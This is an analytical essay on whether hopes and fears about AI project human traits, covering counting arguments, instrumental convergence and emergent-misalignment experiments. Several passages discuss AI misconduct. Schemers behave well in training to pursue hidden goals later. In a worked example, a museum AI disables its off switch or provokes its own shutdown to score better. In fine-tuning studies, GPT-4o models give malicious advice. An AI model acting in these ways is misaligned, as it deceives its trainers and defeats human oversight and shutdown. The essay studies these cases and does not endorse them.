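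One of his exceptions is trusting an astrologer who makes a very detailed prediction about your life. Such a prediction is probably false because it could fail in many ways, which made it improbable before the astrologer made it. Its basis in astrology isn't evidence against it. A hope for friendly AI might resemble the eight-ball's "yes" or the astrologer's prediction, depending on how probable friendliness was to begin with.

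### What the diagnosis does to a probability

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a certain AI will be friendly, before you take anybody's intuition into account. (The figure is only for illustration.) An observer then tells you they have a strong feeling that it will be friendly. How far this should move you depends on how likely the observer was to feel hopeful about a friendly AI, and how likely about an unfriendly one. Bayes's rule gives the calculation:

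new odds = old odds × (chance of hope if friendly ÷ chance of hope if unfriendly)

The old odds that the AI is friendly are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. If the observer would feel hopeful 80% of the time about either a friendly or an unfriendly AI, you multiply the odds by 1, so they stay the same. If the observer's mind resembles the AI in some relevant way, the chance of feeling hopeful might be 80% for a friendly AI and 20% for an unfriendly one. You then multiply the odds by 4, which gives 12 to 7, or a probability of about 63% that the AI is friendly.

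| Chance of hope if the AI is friendly | Chance of hope if it is unfriendly | New probability that it is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 40% | 80% | 18% |

If the hope is pure projection, it comes from the observer's own preferences, which are the same whatever the AI is like, so the probability of friendliness stays at 30%. Anyone who mistook the projection for insight and went up to 63% should return to 30% when you expose it. That large correction makes the diagnosis worth having. But somebody who continues down to 10% because the hope was silly is wrongly treating the silliness as evidence against friendliness.

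As the last row shows, going lower would require people to feel hopeful more often about unfriendly AIs than about friendly ones. This is plausible if the hopeful person is building the AI, because a builder who feels sure that it will be friendly may skip the work needed to make it so. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes researchers rather like this. But you would need evidence that hopeful builders are more careless, and the argument wouldn't apply to an observer who has no influence over the design.

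So everything depends on the 30%. Yudkowsky started much lower, partly because he thought there could be so many kinds of mind.

### The map of possible minds

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a larger but still tiny circle around it contains all biological life. The rest of the map contains other possible minds. The map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, which also includes natural selection. Any two AI designs might be less alike than a human and a petunia. He writes that this "enormous space of possibilities" is what "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

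The map is a good reason not to infer "it will want what I want" from "it's an AI". Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later statement of the idea, says that people tend to ask about AIs as if they were a tribe across the river with peculiar customs, when the answer to most questions may depend on the exact design. It also says that a claim about all possible AIs is much more doubtful than a claim that at least one AI has some property. That applies to pessimists too, because "no AI will be kind" is a claim about all possible AIs.

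Bostrom (2012) uses the same picture in *The Superintelligent Will*. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours among all possible minds, and seem very different to us only because we are used to comparing humans with one another. Bostrom then argues for the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

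The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of our choosing would be easy in practice. It also doesn't imply that this would be hard. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong explicitly defends only the claim that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal.

Bostrom uses facts beyond the range of possible minds to predict what a superintelligence will want. If its designers are competent enough to build in a stable goal, you can expect it to pursue that goal. If someone makes it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. He also thinks you can predict some convergent instrumental goals, such as survival, without knowing its final goal, but you can't tell from those whether it is kind.

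Yudkowsky's chapter gives a similar reason why exposing a projection doesn't settle whether an AI will be unfriendly. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers, but engineers build chips that multiply because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, a civil engineer can design a bridge that will carry 30 tons without knowing how much weight an arbitrary structure would bear. Most possible arrangements of steel would make terrible bridges, but nobody takes this as evidence that the next bridge will fall down.

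Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers didn't understand their designs as well as bridge engineers understand theirs. That may be a very good reason to worry, but it is a fact about the researchers, and you couldn't have learned it by exposing a projection in someone's beliefs about AI.

### Aliens without a sense of humour

Yudkowsky did use the map to make predictions in late 2008, when he and Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI might overtake people. Their book of the debate includes his post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008). An antiprediction is a forecast that sounds surprisingly specific but only rules out something very improbable.

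In his example, a news reporter asked a man in Australia about his chances in a new lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, because either he would win or he wouldn't. He relied on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when you have no reason to favour one. The man applied it to "win" and "not win", while Yudkowsky applied it to the millions of possible combinations of balls, only one of which would win. Predicting "You won't win" therefore requires no special knowledge of the draw, even though it may sound bold.

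Yudkowsky then makes the antiprediction that if we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humour. He says he is predicting only that they will fall outside a narrow region of mind design space, although to a human the claim seems to give them an odd feature. By the same reasoning, "the AI won't be kind" would also be an antiprediction.

One reader objected that useful traits may evolve many times. Rhyme seems peculiar to humans, but any creature would remember a poem more easily if one word brought similar-sounding words to mind. Another reader replied that an unsociable creature would have no use for humour. Both discussed what might cause a mind to have a sense of humour, which is a better way to settle the question than counting the minds without one.

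The lottery example works because the organisers design the draw to make every combination equally likely. Without that knowledge, the probability you assign depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows this. He imagined an AI that runs on two-gigahertz processors and rapidly improves itself, and argued that it would probably need either fewer than 10¹⁵ steps, which takes about a week, or more than 10¹⁹, which takes over a century, because the region between isn't very wide. That region looks narrow if you give every power of ten the same space, but if you give every step the same space, it takes up 99.99% of the range from zero to 10¹⁹. Yudkowsky did call this "a pretty naive version" of his argument about timing.

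*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle from geometry. You draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, and then choose a chord of the circle at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? It depends on how you choose it:

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them: 1/3.
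- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it: 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint: 1/4.

All three methods spread the probability evenly over something, and "at random" doesn't tell you which to use.

### From possible to probable

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often slide from Bostrom's claim about possible minds to a claim about probable ones. It quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who describes a scenario in which an AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. It also quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He points out that the target is a tiny part of an enormous space, and asks why, without some specific reason, "we should believe we will hit the target".

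Part of the answer is that the people building AI are trying to give it motives we can live with. Hardly any software engineers want to wipe out the world, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* treats this as perhaps the most important reason to expect AIs with acceptable motives. If engineers are good enough at producing the motives they intend, the number of possible motives won't matter. They could still fail disastrously, but even then the AI's motives wouldn't be a random draw from all the possible ones.

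*Counting arguments in AI safety* makes a similar point about animals. It supposes that, of all the possible organisms with DNA that makes them at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would have legs and most would be blobs of brain. You might therefore expect intelligent animals to be legless, but it turns out not to be very hard for a selection process to produce legs. It acknowledges that we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that reliably produces AIs that won't kill us.

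### The networks that should have failed

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack a version of the argument that concerns scheming. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith argued that a great many goals could make an AI do this, while a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well. On this argument, training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

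Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible answers. The researchers trained the network on 992 of the problems. The number of rules that get all 992 right is 19,999 raised to the power of 99,999,008, and almost all of them get nearly every other problem wrong. By the counting argument, the network should therefore fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to solve them.

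The network can represent the bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by deliberately training networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training instead produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though the bad networks were often very similar to it.

Steven Byrnes replied that Belrose and Pope had wrongly counted rules instead of the programs that carry them out. Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and a simple rule needs 20 of those bits. The other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs follow that rule. A complicated rule that needs 60 bits leaves only 40 free, so 2⁴⁰ programs follow it, about a trillion times fewer. The rule for addition is much shorter than a long list of wrong answers, so counting programs correctly predicts that the network will learn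 to add.

Byrnes thinks it still predicts bad goals. A program has to use bits to specify helpfulness, but not to take its goal from whatever random bits are in memory. If the AI is clever enough to scheme, it will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so its trainers can't infer its goal from good performance.

Another participant asked what the counting adds once you have weighted everything by simplicity, and cited a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds, it learned to go for the coin, although an enormous number of bizarre rules also fitted those rounds.

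The experiment gives some support to each side, because training produced the wrong goal but a little variety in the data corrected it. Byrnes agreed that these game-playing AIs were nowhere near able to scheme, and that counting arguments are negligible evidence when scheming isn't a real possibility. The remaining dispute is about how training selects goals in an AI that can deceive its trainers, and settling it requires knowing how the training works.

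Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a definite inner goal to count. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If most of the dots around it are flies, it catches the same number either way. On their view, evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved well in situations they were likely to meet, which didn't require selecting one target over the other. They say the same of AI training.

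A frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving object gets fed as long as most of those objects are flies. If it were surrounded by drifting soot, it would do much better if it were after flies themselves. Yudkowsky raised the same difficulty with his example of an AI that is trained to produce human smiles and could end up making tiny molecular smiley faces instead.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of future AIs spontaneously becoming schemers is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main argument doesn't support an estimate that low, because refuting an argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, just as exposing a projection only removes a reason for hope. They would also need positive evidence that training avoids schemers. They offer some, but give each reason only a sentence or two. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs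 change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape.

### Ignorance mistaken for chance

None of these critics calls the counting argument an example of form B, Jaynes's name for mistaking your own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature. *Counting arguments in AI safety* comes close when it complains that people who simplify the space of minds in different ways argue as if they disagreed about the minds themselves. The comparison with Jaynes is still useful, because two quite different claims can sound alike:

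- "I have no idea what this AI will want, so I think it probably won't be kind."
- "This AI's goals will be a random draw, so it would be a fluke if it were kind."

Someone who moves from "I have no idea" to "it's a random draw" commits form B, because they turn a report of their own ignorance into a claim about how AIs get their goals. That claim is wrong. Training may start from random settings, but the data, the rewards and the design then strongly influence the result. Even if the builders can't predict that result, their ignorance isn't what produces it.

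You can tell whether someone is mistaking their ignorance for a fact about the AI by how they respond to new information. Jaynes gives the example of ten trials where you start with a probability of 0.46 of getting at least eight successes. If only three of the first six trials succeed, eight is out of reach, and the 0.46 no longer matters. If your low probability of kindness expresses ignorance, it should be just as easy to replace when you learn how the AI was trained and how it behaved in new situations. Someone who still cites the size of mind design space after learning this is treating their original ignorance as a fact about the AI.

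Yudkowsky mostly avoids the mistake himself. In *Probability is in the Mind* he endorses Jaynes's view that probabilities express ignorance, and in his post on antipredictions he describes his starting point as close to a maximum-entropy prior, which describes somebody's information. But a maximum-entropy prior still has to agree with what you know. A distribution that treats every possible mind alike leaves out our knowledge that people build AIs for particular purposes, test them and try to correct the ones that behave badly.

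### Isn't a wide prior just honest?

A reader of *Counting arguments in AI safety* defended the wide prior. Of the many ways to spread your uncertainty over possible minds, the reader argued, almost none give much probability to minds that value human happiness. Making such minds likely takes very specific information. The reader argued that, before knowing anything else, we clearly shouldn't think it 50-50 that a superintelligence will spend its time building catgirls, and that the same goes for kindness. Someone who says "it will either be kind or it won't, so it's 50-50" is reasoning like a lottery player who thinks the odds are even because a ticket either wins or loses.

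The author replied that this was "just a counting argument about counting arguments". It is still a decent argument, because if nearly every reasonable way of dividing the possibilities makes kindness rare, you need some reason to expect kindness. The author later agreed that counting provides some evidence, and thought Belrose and Pope might disagree.

But judging by the reader's own figures, the count may matter little. The reader, who thinks the counting argument is sound, put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at around 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹. The estimate rose to about 20% for a network that had first gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict large amounts of data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. These were the first numbers that came to mind, and the reader offered them only as an illustration. The reader also said that almost all the work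 is in finding out how training changes the distribution.

A wide prior also leaves open what an unkind AI would do. An AI that wants to count sand isn't kind, but it is dangerous only if counting sand leads it to harm us. The usual reason to expect this is that it would pursue convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite work by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggesting that some traditional arguments for such goals may fail if you assume total ignorance about what the AI wants. The same assumption may therefore make kindness look improbable and also weaken the case that the AI would seek power.

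Yudkowsky's more recent case, made with Nate Soares, relies more on how developers train AI. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay criticizing their case, their central claim is that methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, and they support it with an analogy to evolution. Evidence about training can count for or against that claim, whatever the size of mind design space.

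They still rely on counting to some extent. The website for their book, quoted by a participant in the discussion of Belrose and Pope, says an AI might pursue something other than what it was trained to pursue "because there are many ways to perform well in training". This counts only the goals that fit the training, which are far fewer than all possible goals. But an enormous number of rules also fitted the 992 addition problems, and the network still learned to add.

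## Do fears of AI project human traits too?

Some fears of AI project human traits, as Yudkowsky argued for most of a chapter in 2001. His critics go further and say that his later fear, that an AI will take control to reach its goals, projects human traits as much as the hopes he criticised. Some add that he and his allies scrutinise hopes much more than fears, or that people can't describe the danger without human words such as "want" and "scheme". A good answer to one of these complaints may not answer the others.

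### Alpha males and elephants

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known version of the charge in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal and doesn't supply the goal. In his view, tyrants exist because natural selection shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate, and machines have no such history.

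Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2001, and Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. But that separation also implies that intelligence doesn't make a machine want to leave us alone, any more than it makes it want to rule us. Pinker finds it telling that many prophets of AI never suppose it will "naturally develop along female lines", solving problems with no wish to dominate anyone. This works as a joke at their expense, because plenty of intelligent people have no wish to rule. As a forecast, it still projects human traits onto machines, since women's motives also have an evolutionary history that machines lack.

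Pinker also considers a danger that doesn't depend on an AI having the motives of an alpha male. An AI could be so good at pursuing one of its goals, such as getting energy, that it tramples on human safety. He doesn't call this fear a projection. He answers that engineers will have plenty of time to add safeguards, because progress in AI is "hype-defyingly slow". That prediction has held up poorly, and so has his doubt that anyone would have a lasting economic motive to build a machine as capable as a human mind.

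Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, blamed "the mostly male writers who concoct such dystopias" for depicting AIs as greedy, vengeful and warlike. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objects that Shermer seems to think a superintelligence would need consciousness or emotions to be a threat.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* for Scientific American in 2019. They argue that people link intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain dominance. In their view, intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate "any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males do fight for dominance, because only the strongest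 get to mate. If we had descended from elephants, LeCun and Zador suggest, we might link intelligence with cooperation instead.

This argument does diagnose projection, because it traces the expectation to the history of the people who hold it. It is a good reason to stop treating Skynet, the murderous computer in *The Terminator*, as a forecast. But the male elephants fight because winning gets them something else. An AI could seek control without an inherited drive to do so if it worked out that control was useful.

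In an interview with the journalist Billy Perrigo, LeCun said that orangutans have no drive to dominate because it would be useless to them. Perrigo answered that this was why humans were the dominant species and orangutans weren't. People have cleared a lot of orangutan forest for timber and palm oil without any wish to rule over orangutans.

LeCun himself predicts that AI will be subservient because we set its goals. In a post quoted by Futurism, he wrote that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Engineers may be right to aim for something like this. But submission comes from the same social hierarchies as dominance, and the word "simply" implies that engineers already know how to build such drives.

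### A devil in Silicon Valley's image

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang blamed a narrower group, Silicon Valley's capitalists. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and keeps improving itself until it covers the world in strawberry fields. To Chiang, this sounded like a technology company that puts growth above everything else. He wrote that the capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon, 2017). He argued that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates assume an AI will stop at nothing because they had behaved that way themselves.

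The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He pointed out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but this doesn't mean that stars are the real fusion power plants or that nobody will ever build one. He also noticed that Chiang was using the psychologists' idea of projection, in which people avoid thinking about their own faults by seeing them in others. The illustrator of the magazine cover forgot that the alien might have different tastes, but he wasn't avoiding a fault of his own.

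The dates don't fit Chiang's explanation very well either. In 2001, Yudkowsky was already describing an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware. He worked for a tiny non-profit at the time and had no large company to feel guilty about. Chiang may still be right about why the idea later appealed to rich executives. But if a company can do great harm in pursuit of one target, without malice toward the people harmed, it is a real example of what people who fear AI have in mind.

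### How common is the mistake?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for hidden assumptions in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and concluded that anthropomorphic ideas of AI prevail in them. Blatant examples include one author who defines intelligent machines as sentient and another who expects AI to develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". But knowing that it could stop running does not by itself give a machine a reason to mind.

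The review uses "anthropomorphic" broadly, though. It includes comparisons of humans and machines at chess, Go and exams, which concern AI's abilities. It says only that "a considerable proportion" of the papers connect loss of control with mental states such as consciousness. It also leaves out blogs and books, where much of the argument takes place. One of the 81 papers, by Leggett, turns Chiang's comparison into a warning, saying we have already built a "corporate market machine" that is better than any human at manipulating people.

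In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that human traits are projected onto AI in one family of risk scenarios, those based on the assumption that any intelligent actor will tend to dominate and exploit because natural selection shaped humans and other animals that way. Grba's example is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The charge of projecting human traits doesn't fit Bostrom's 2012 argument, which opens with a section called "Avoiding anthropomorphism". He says that an AI could be far less humanlike than an alien. An alien would have evolved, so it might care about food, injury and its young, while an AI needn't care about any of them for their own sake. Grba objects that a program built to pursue a set goal has no reason to make domination its "ultimate purpose". Bostrom's argument treats control as something that may be useful for other purposes, so it doesn't require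 domination to be the ultimate one.

Quillette (2017) argues instead that people evolved to fear capable outsiders and now react to AI as they do to aliens and ghosts. An ancestor who found the tracks of 20 strangers would have been more frightened than one who found a single set. This might well explain why AI scares people, but as with tracing a hope to a wish, explaining where the fear comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken, and the ancestor who ran from 20 strangers may have been right to do so.

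### The AI that had to stay on

The main reply to the critics is that an AI could resist a shutdown without any human feelings. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took specific steps to prevent it. Bostrom developed this into his account of convergent instrumental goals. An agent that wants to bring something about will often have a better chance if it still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself.

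Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He points out that people file tax returns because not filing would interfere with many other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

Suppose an AI has to catalogue a museum's photographs by Friday, and always takes whichever action gives the best chance of a finished catalogue. If it keeps running, that chance is 95%. But there is a 50% chance that a technician will switch it off first, and nobody else will do the work. If the AI leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is half of 95%, or 47.5%. It could also disable the switch, which would use up a little time and leave it with a 94% chance. (The figures are only for illustration.)

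Pinker asked why an AI would want to disable its safeguards. This AI disables the switch because doing so scores 94, while leaving it alone scores 47.5. It doesn't fear death or resent the technician.

With slightly different facts, the same AI leaves the switch alone:

| Situation | Chance of success if it leaves the switch alone | Chance if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else will finish the catalogue | 47.5% | 94% |
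| A copy of the AI will take over if the technician switches it off | 95% | 94% |
| Nobody else will finish, and there is a 60% chance that the technician will notice the tampering and shut it down for good | 47.5% | 37.6% |

The case with the copy is the best evidence that this argument isn't a projection. Few people would accept death calmly because an identical twin could finish their work, but Bostrom expects software to behave roughly this way. An AI that can easily duplicate itself may have little reason to preserve one particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on. You would be unlikely to predict this by imagining yourself in the machine's place.

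The designers could also count a shutdown by the technician as a success equal to a finished catalogue. Leaving the switch alone would then succeed 97.5% of the time, while disabling it would still succeed 94% of the time, so the AI would leave the switch alone. But the AI could do better by provoking the technician into switching it off immediately, which would be certain to count as a success.

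This argument does not show that an AI that disables its off switch would go on to end humanity. Bostrom says only that agents would care about survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range of conditions". The museum's AI has no reason to keep its switch disabled after Friday. A catastrophe would require an AI that had a much larger goal, gave little weight to the people in its way, and had enough power to overcome them.

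### Is the planner a human in disguise?

For the example to work, the AI must compare plans, foresee what the technician might do, keep the same goal until Friday and consider actions outside its job, such as tampering with switches. Critics can say that this tireless, consistent planner is just an idealised human with the feelings removed.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao calls the underlying mistake "hyperanthropomorphism" and argues that many of the words people use for minds are "pseudo-trait terms". He thinks these words are attempts to refer to the fact that there is something it is like to be a bat or a human. His argument is a problem for anyone who expects AI to become dangerous by gaining consciousness. It doesn't affect the museum example, because a program can compare 94 with 47.5 whether or not it is conscious.

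Economists were using a planner of this kind long before the argument about AI. In December 2008, Yudkowsky complained that Robin Hanson's forecasts relied on "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans". Hanson replied, in an exchange reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), that people usually complain of the opposite. He said economists assume that people live forever, know everything, make no mistakes and have stable, selfish desires, unless there is a reason to be more realistic. As a first approximation, he wrote, economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or humans. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs are "more like economic agents than humans are", except that he thought the models left out an AI's ability to expand and redesign its own brain.

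He may have been right, but a planner unlike real people may also be unlike real machines. If you assume that an AI has a steady goal and a planner serving it, you may be committing Jaynes's form A, which is treating an untested guess as a fact.

The model didn't settle how worried to be, either. Hanson thought economists understood how completely selfish creatures could cooperate, and that a world economy made up of them would need only somewhat more policing. Yudkowsky feared that AIs would cooperate so easily that they would exclude humans from their legal systems.

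In *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since given a reason to expect AIs that plan, and it doesn't depend on picturing a person. To predict a strong chess program's next move, they say, you should ask which move is most likely to win, rather than imagine a human opponent or a mindless automaton. They expect AIs to act as if they want things because "want-like behavior helps with winning", and they say AI researchers hope to build systems that win in the same way at varied tasks in the real world.

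This argument doesn't apply to every system that pursues a goal. A chess program pursues checkmate relentlessly, but it doesn't try to stop you unplugging it, because it considers only moves on the board. An AI that can send messages and run other programs has many more actions to consider, and might find one that affects its own off switch. A system can also be good at planning without pursuing anything. It may tell you the best way to finish the catalogue if you ask, and be equally good at telling you how to ruin it. Whether an AI behaves like the museum's planner depends on what its developers build and how they train it, so researchers have to test actual systems to find out.

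### Wanting without feeling

Bau (2026) objects to talk of AIs as if they were people who make decisions. However capable AI becomes, Bau writes, it will be like a plant growing toward the sun, "A process that optimizes, not a subject that decides." Bau is mainly concerned with responsibility, and argues that humans should decide what kind of world they want because they have to live with the results. You can accept all of this and still worry about the museum's AI. It is only a process that optimizes, but such a process can do damage without deciding to, as tree roots do when they break a drain.

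Describing AI in human terms can still mislead people, including experts. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) gives the example of researchers who say that a language model "hallucinates" when it confidently produces a false answer. It identifies five anthropomorphic assumptions that influence research on these models, such as the idea that models must reason in natural language, and describes alternatives that don't depend on those assumptions.

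Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid the problem by defining "want." In *Resources for Chapter 3*, another part of the supplement, they explain that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes and adapts when it meets obstacles, whether or not it has humanlike feelings. The definition is clear enough, but readers who keep seeing the word may still assume the AI has those feelings.

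You can check how much a human word contributes by taking it out. "The AI wants to stay on" can be rewritten as "The AI takes the action that keeps it running, because that gives the catalogue a better chance" without changing the prediction. "The AI resents the technician" can't be rewritten this way, because nothing in the calculation depends on how the technician has treated the AI.

"Scheming" is harder to replace, because you have to say that the AI can tell when it is in training, that it has a goal extending beyond training, and that it behaves well now for the sake of that goal. Any of these claims could be false of a particular system, so each needs evidence. The single word makes it easy to forget this and imagine a villain.

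Hopeful words need the same treatment. LeCun's "drive to submit" might mean that an AI does whatever its user would approve of. But you can't tell from the word "submit" whether the AI would mislead the user to win that approval.

### Did hopes get the harder test?

In 2001, Yudkowsky applied his diagnosis mainly to fears of AI. From 2006 he applied it unevenly, mainly to hopes, though he still sometimes applied it to fears. In November 2008, he asked Hanson whether Hanson was assuming that a more powerful mind would automatically behave in a dominating way. Yudkowsky said that a mind could be more powerful than any other and still be quite Friendly, if it didn't go around killing people or telling them what to do. Pinker made a similar point about intelligence and domination seven years later.

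Another exception came the following month, in Yudkowsky's comment on Hanson's post *The Bad Guy Bias*. Hanson had quoted a *Washington Post* column by Shankar Vedantam, which reported that a tragedy seems worse to people when somebody caused it than when nature or neglect did. The column was about reactions to harms that had already happened. Hanson extended the idea to future harms, adding that this bias should make us worry too much about "evil alien intent" and too little about unintentional catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI when they should have been trying to understand how well-intentioned projects go wrong.

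Yudkowsky was criticising a fear he didn't share here. Correcting the bad guy bias moves attention from villains to accidents, which already worried him. In the more recent *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares predict AIs that "will not hate us" but will have strange, alien preferences. In the book's supplement, they tell readers not to expect human emotions in an AI, and also warn against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that a machine must be rigid and unimaginative. These warnings apply to fears as well as hopes, but again, following them doesn't make the book's own forecast less frightening. One page of the supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, is devoted to answering a long list of what they call "hopes and copes".

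It is fairer to compare the hopes Yudkowsky rejects with the fear he holds. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* offers one test, because he was suspicious there of people who gave up a bad argument and immediately found a new one for the same conclusion. Popular fear of AI looks a little like this, since people used to fear that machines would destroy us out of resentment and now fear that they will destroy us because we are in the way.

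Yudkowsky didn't reach his conclusion that way, because he was still optimistic when he rejected the idea of a rebellious AI in 2001. Either way, the argument about instrumental goals needs an answer on its merits, as a new argument from an optimist would.

He also had a practical reason to concentrate on hopes, since he thought misplaced trust in an AI was the more likely route to catastrophe. This justifies giving hopes more attention, but not accepting weaker evidence for fears.

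At least one writer openly defends a double standard. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* says it is probably wrong, and quite dangerous, to assume that an AI will be safe because humans who behave similarly are mostly harmless. But the post tentatively recommends comparing AI to humans when explaining the risks, because humans are also competent, deceptive and sometimes dangerous. The author treats the two comparisons differently because AIs probably lack our social instincts. However, many listeners who are told to think of an AI as a dangerous person will also imagine traits the author didn't list, such as a temper and a tendency to hold grudges.

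## Does training on human writing make human analogies legitimate?

Human analogies are more legitimate for a language model than they were for natural selection, but only for traits that its training could have passed on. Yudkowsky argued in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* that such analogies require shared causal structure. A biologist's persuasive book doesn't make foxes have smaller litters, but it might change how a language model behaves, since developers train the model on human writing.

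Yudkowsky touched on this possibility in 2001, in his footnote about an AI that hits back because people do so in books. It was a side issue in an argument about an AI that starts from a blank slate, whereas today's leading AIs are first trained on human writing.

### From predicting people to playing one

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, the model answers users as an assistant, and developers reinforce the answers they want. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the model's work.

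*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a story completed by a model that had been through only the first stage, pretraining. In the story, Linda wants a reference from her former colleague David for a job that he secretly wants too, and David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this, a model needs some working account of what David wants and what a person in his position might do about it.

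The three authors work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They propose that pretraining gives a model many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". They think it can be misleading to attribute beliefs and goals to the underlying network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as you would to David.

Unlike your neighbour, the model doesn't have a brain like yours. It resembles people because their motives shaped what they wrote, and their writing shaped the model. This causal link is real, but it carries only what shows up in text. Someone who listens in a bar for long enough can learn to predict what drinkers will say without getting drunk, so it would be a mistake to infer from a good impression of a drunk that they have been drinking. But if they play a drunk on stage every night, you can predict much of the performance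 by thinking about drunks.

If Marks and colleagues are right, training a model to do one thing should make it more like the sort of person who would do it, even in unrelated situations. Researchers have tested this by training models to write bad code.

### The model that learned to write bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes nobody had asked for. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that the effect did not appear when the training answers were secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as teaching material.

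In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They trained some copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers and others on right ones, then tested them on 44 prompts. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become malicious.

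The bank robbery makes more sense if the training shifted the model toward a character who would knowingly give a motorist bad advice, because a narrow habit of giving bad car advice wouldn't explain it.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside the model. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the malicious copies behave better. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy".

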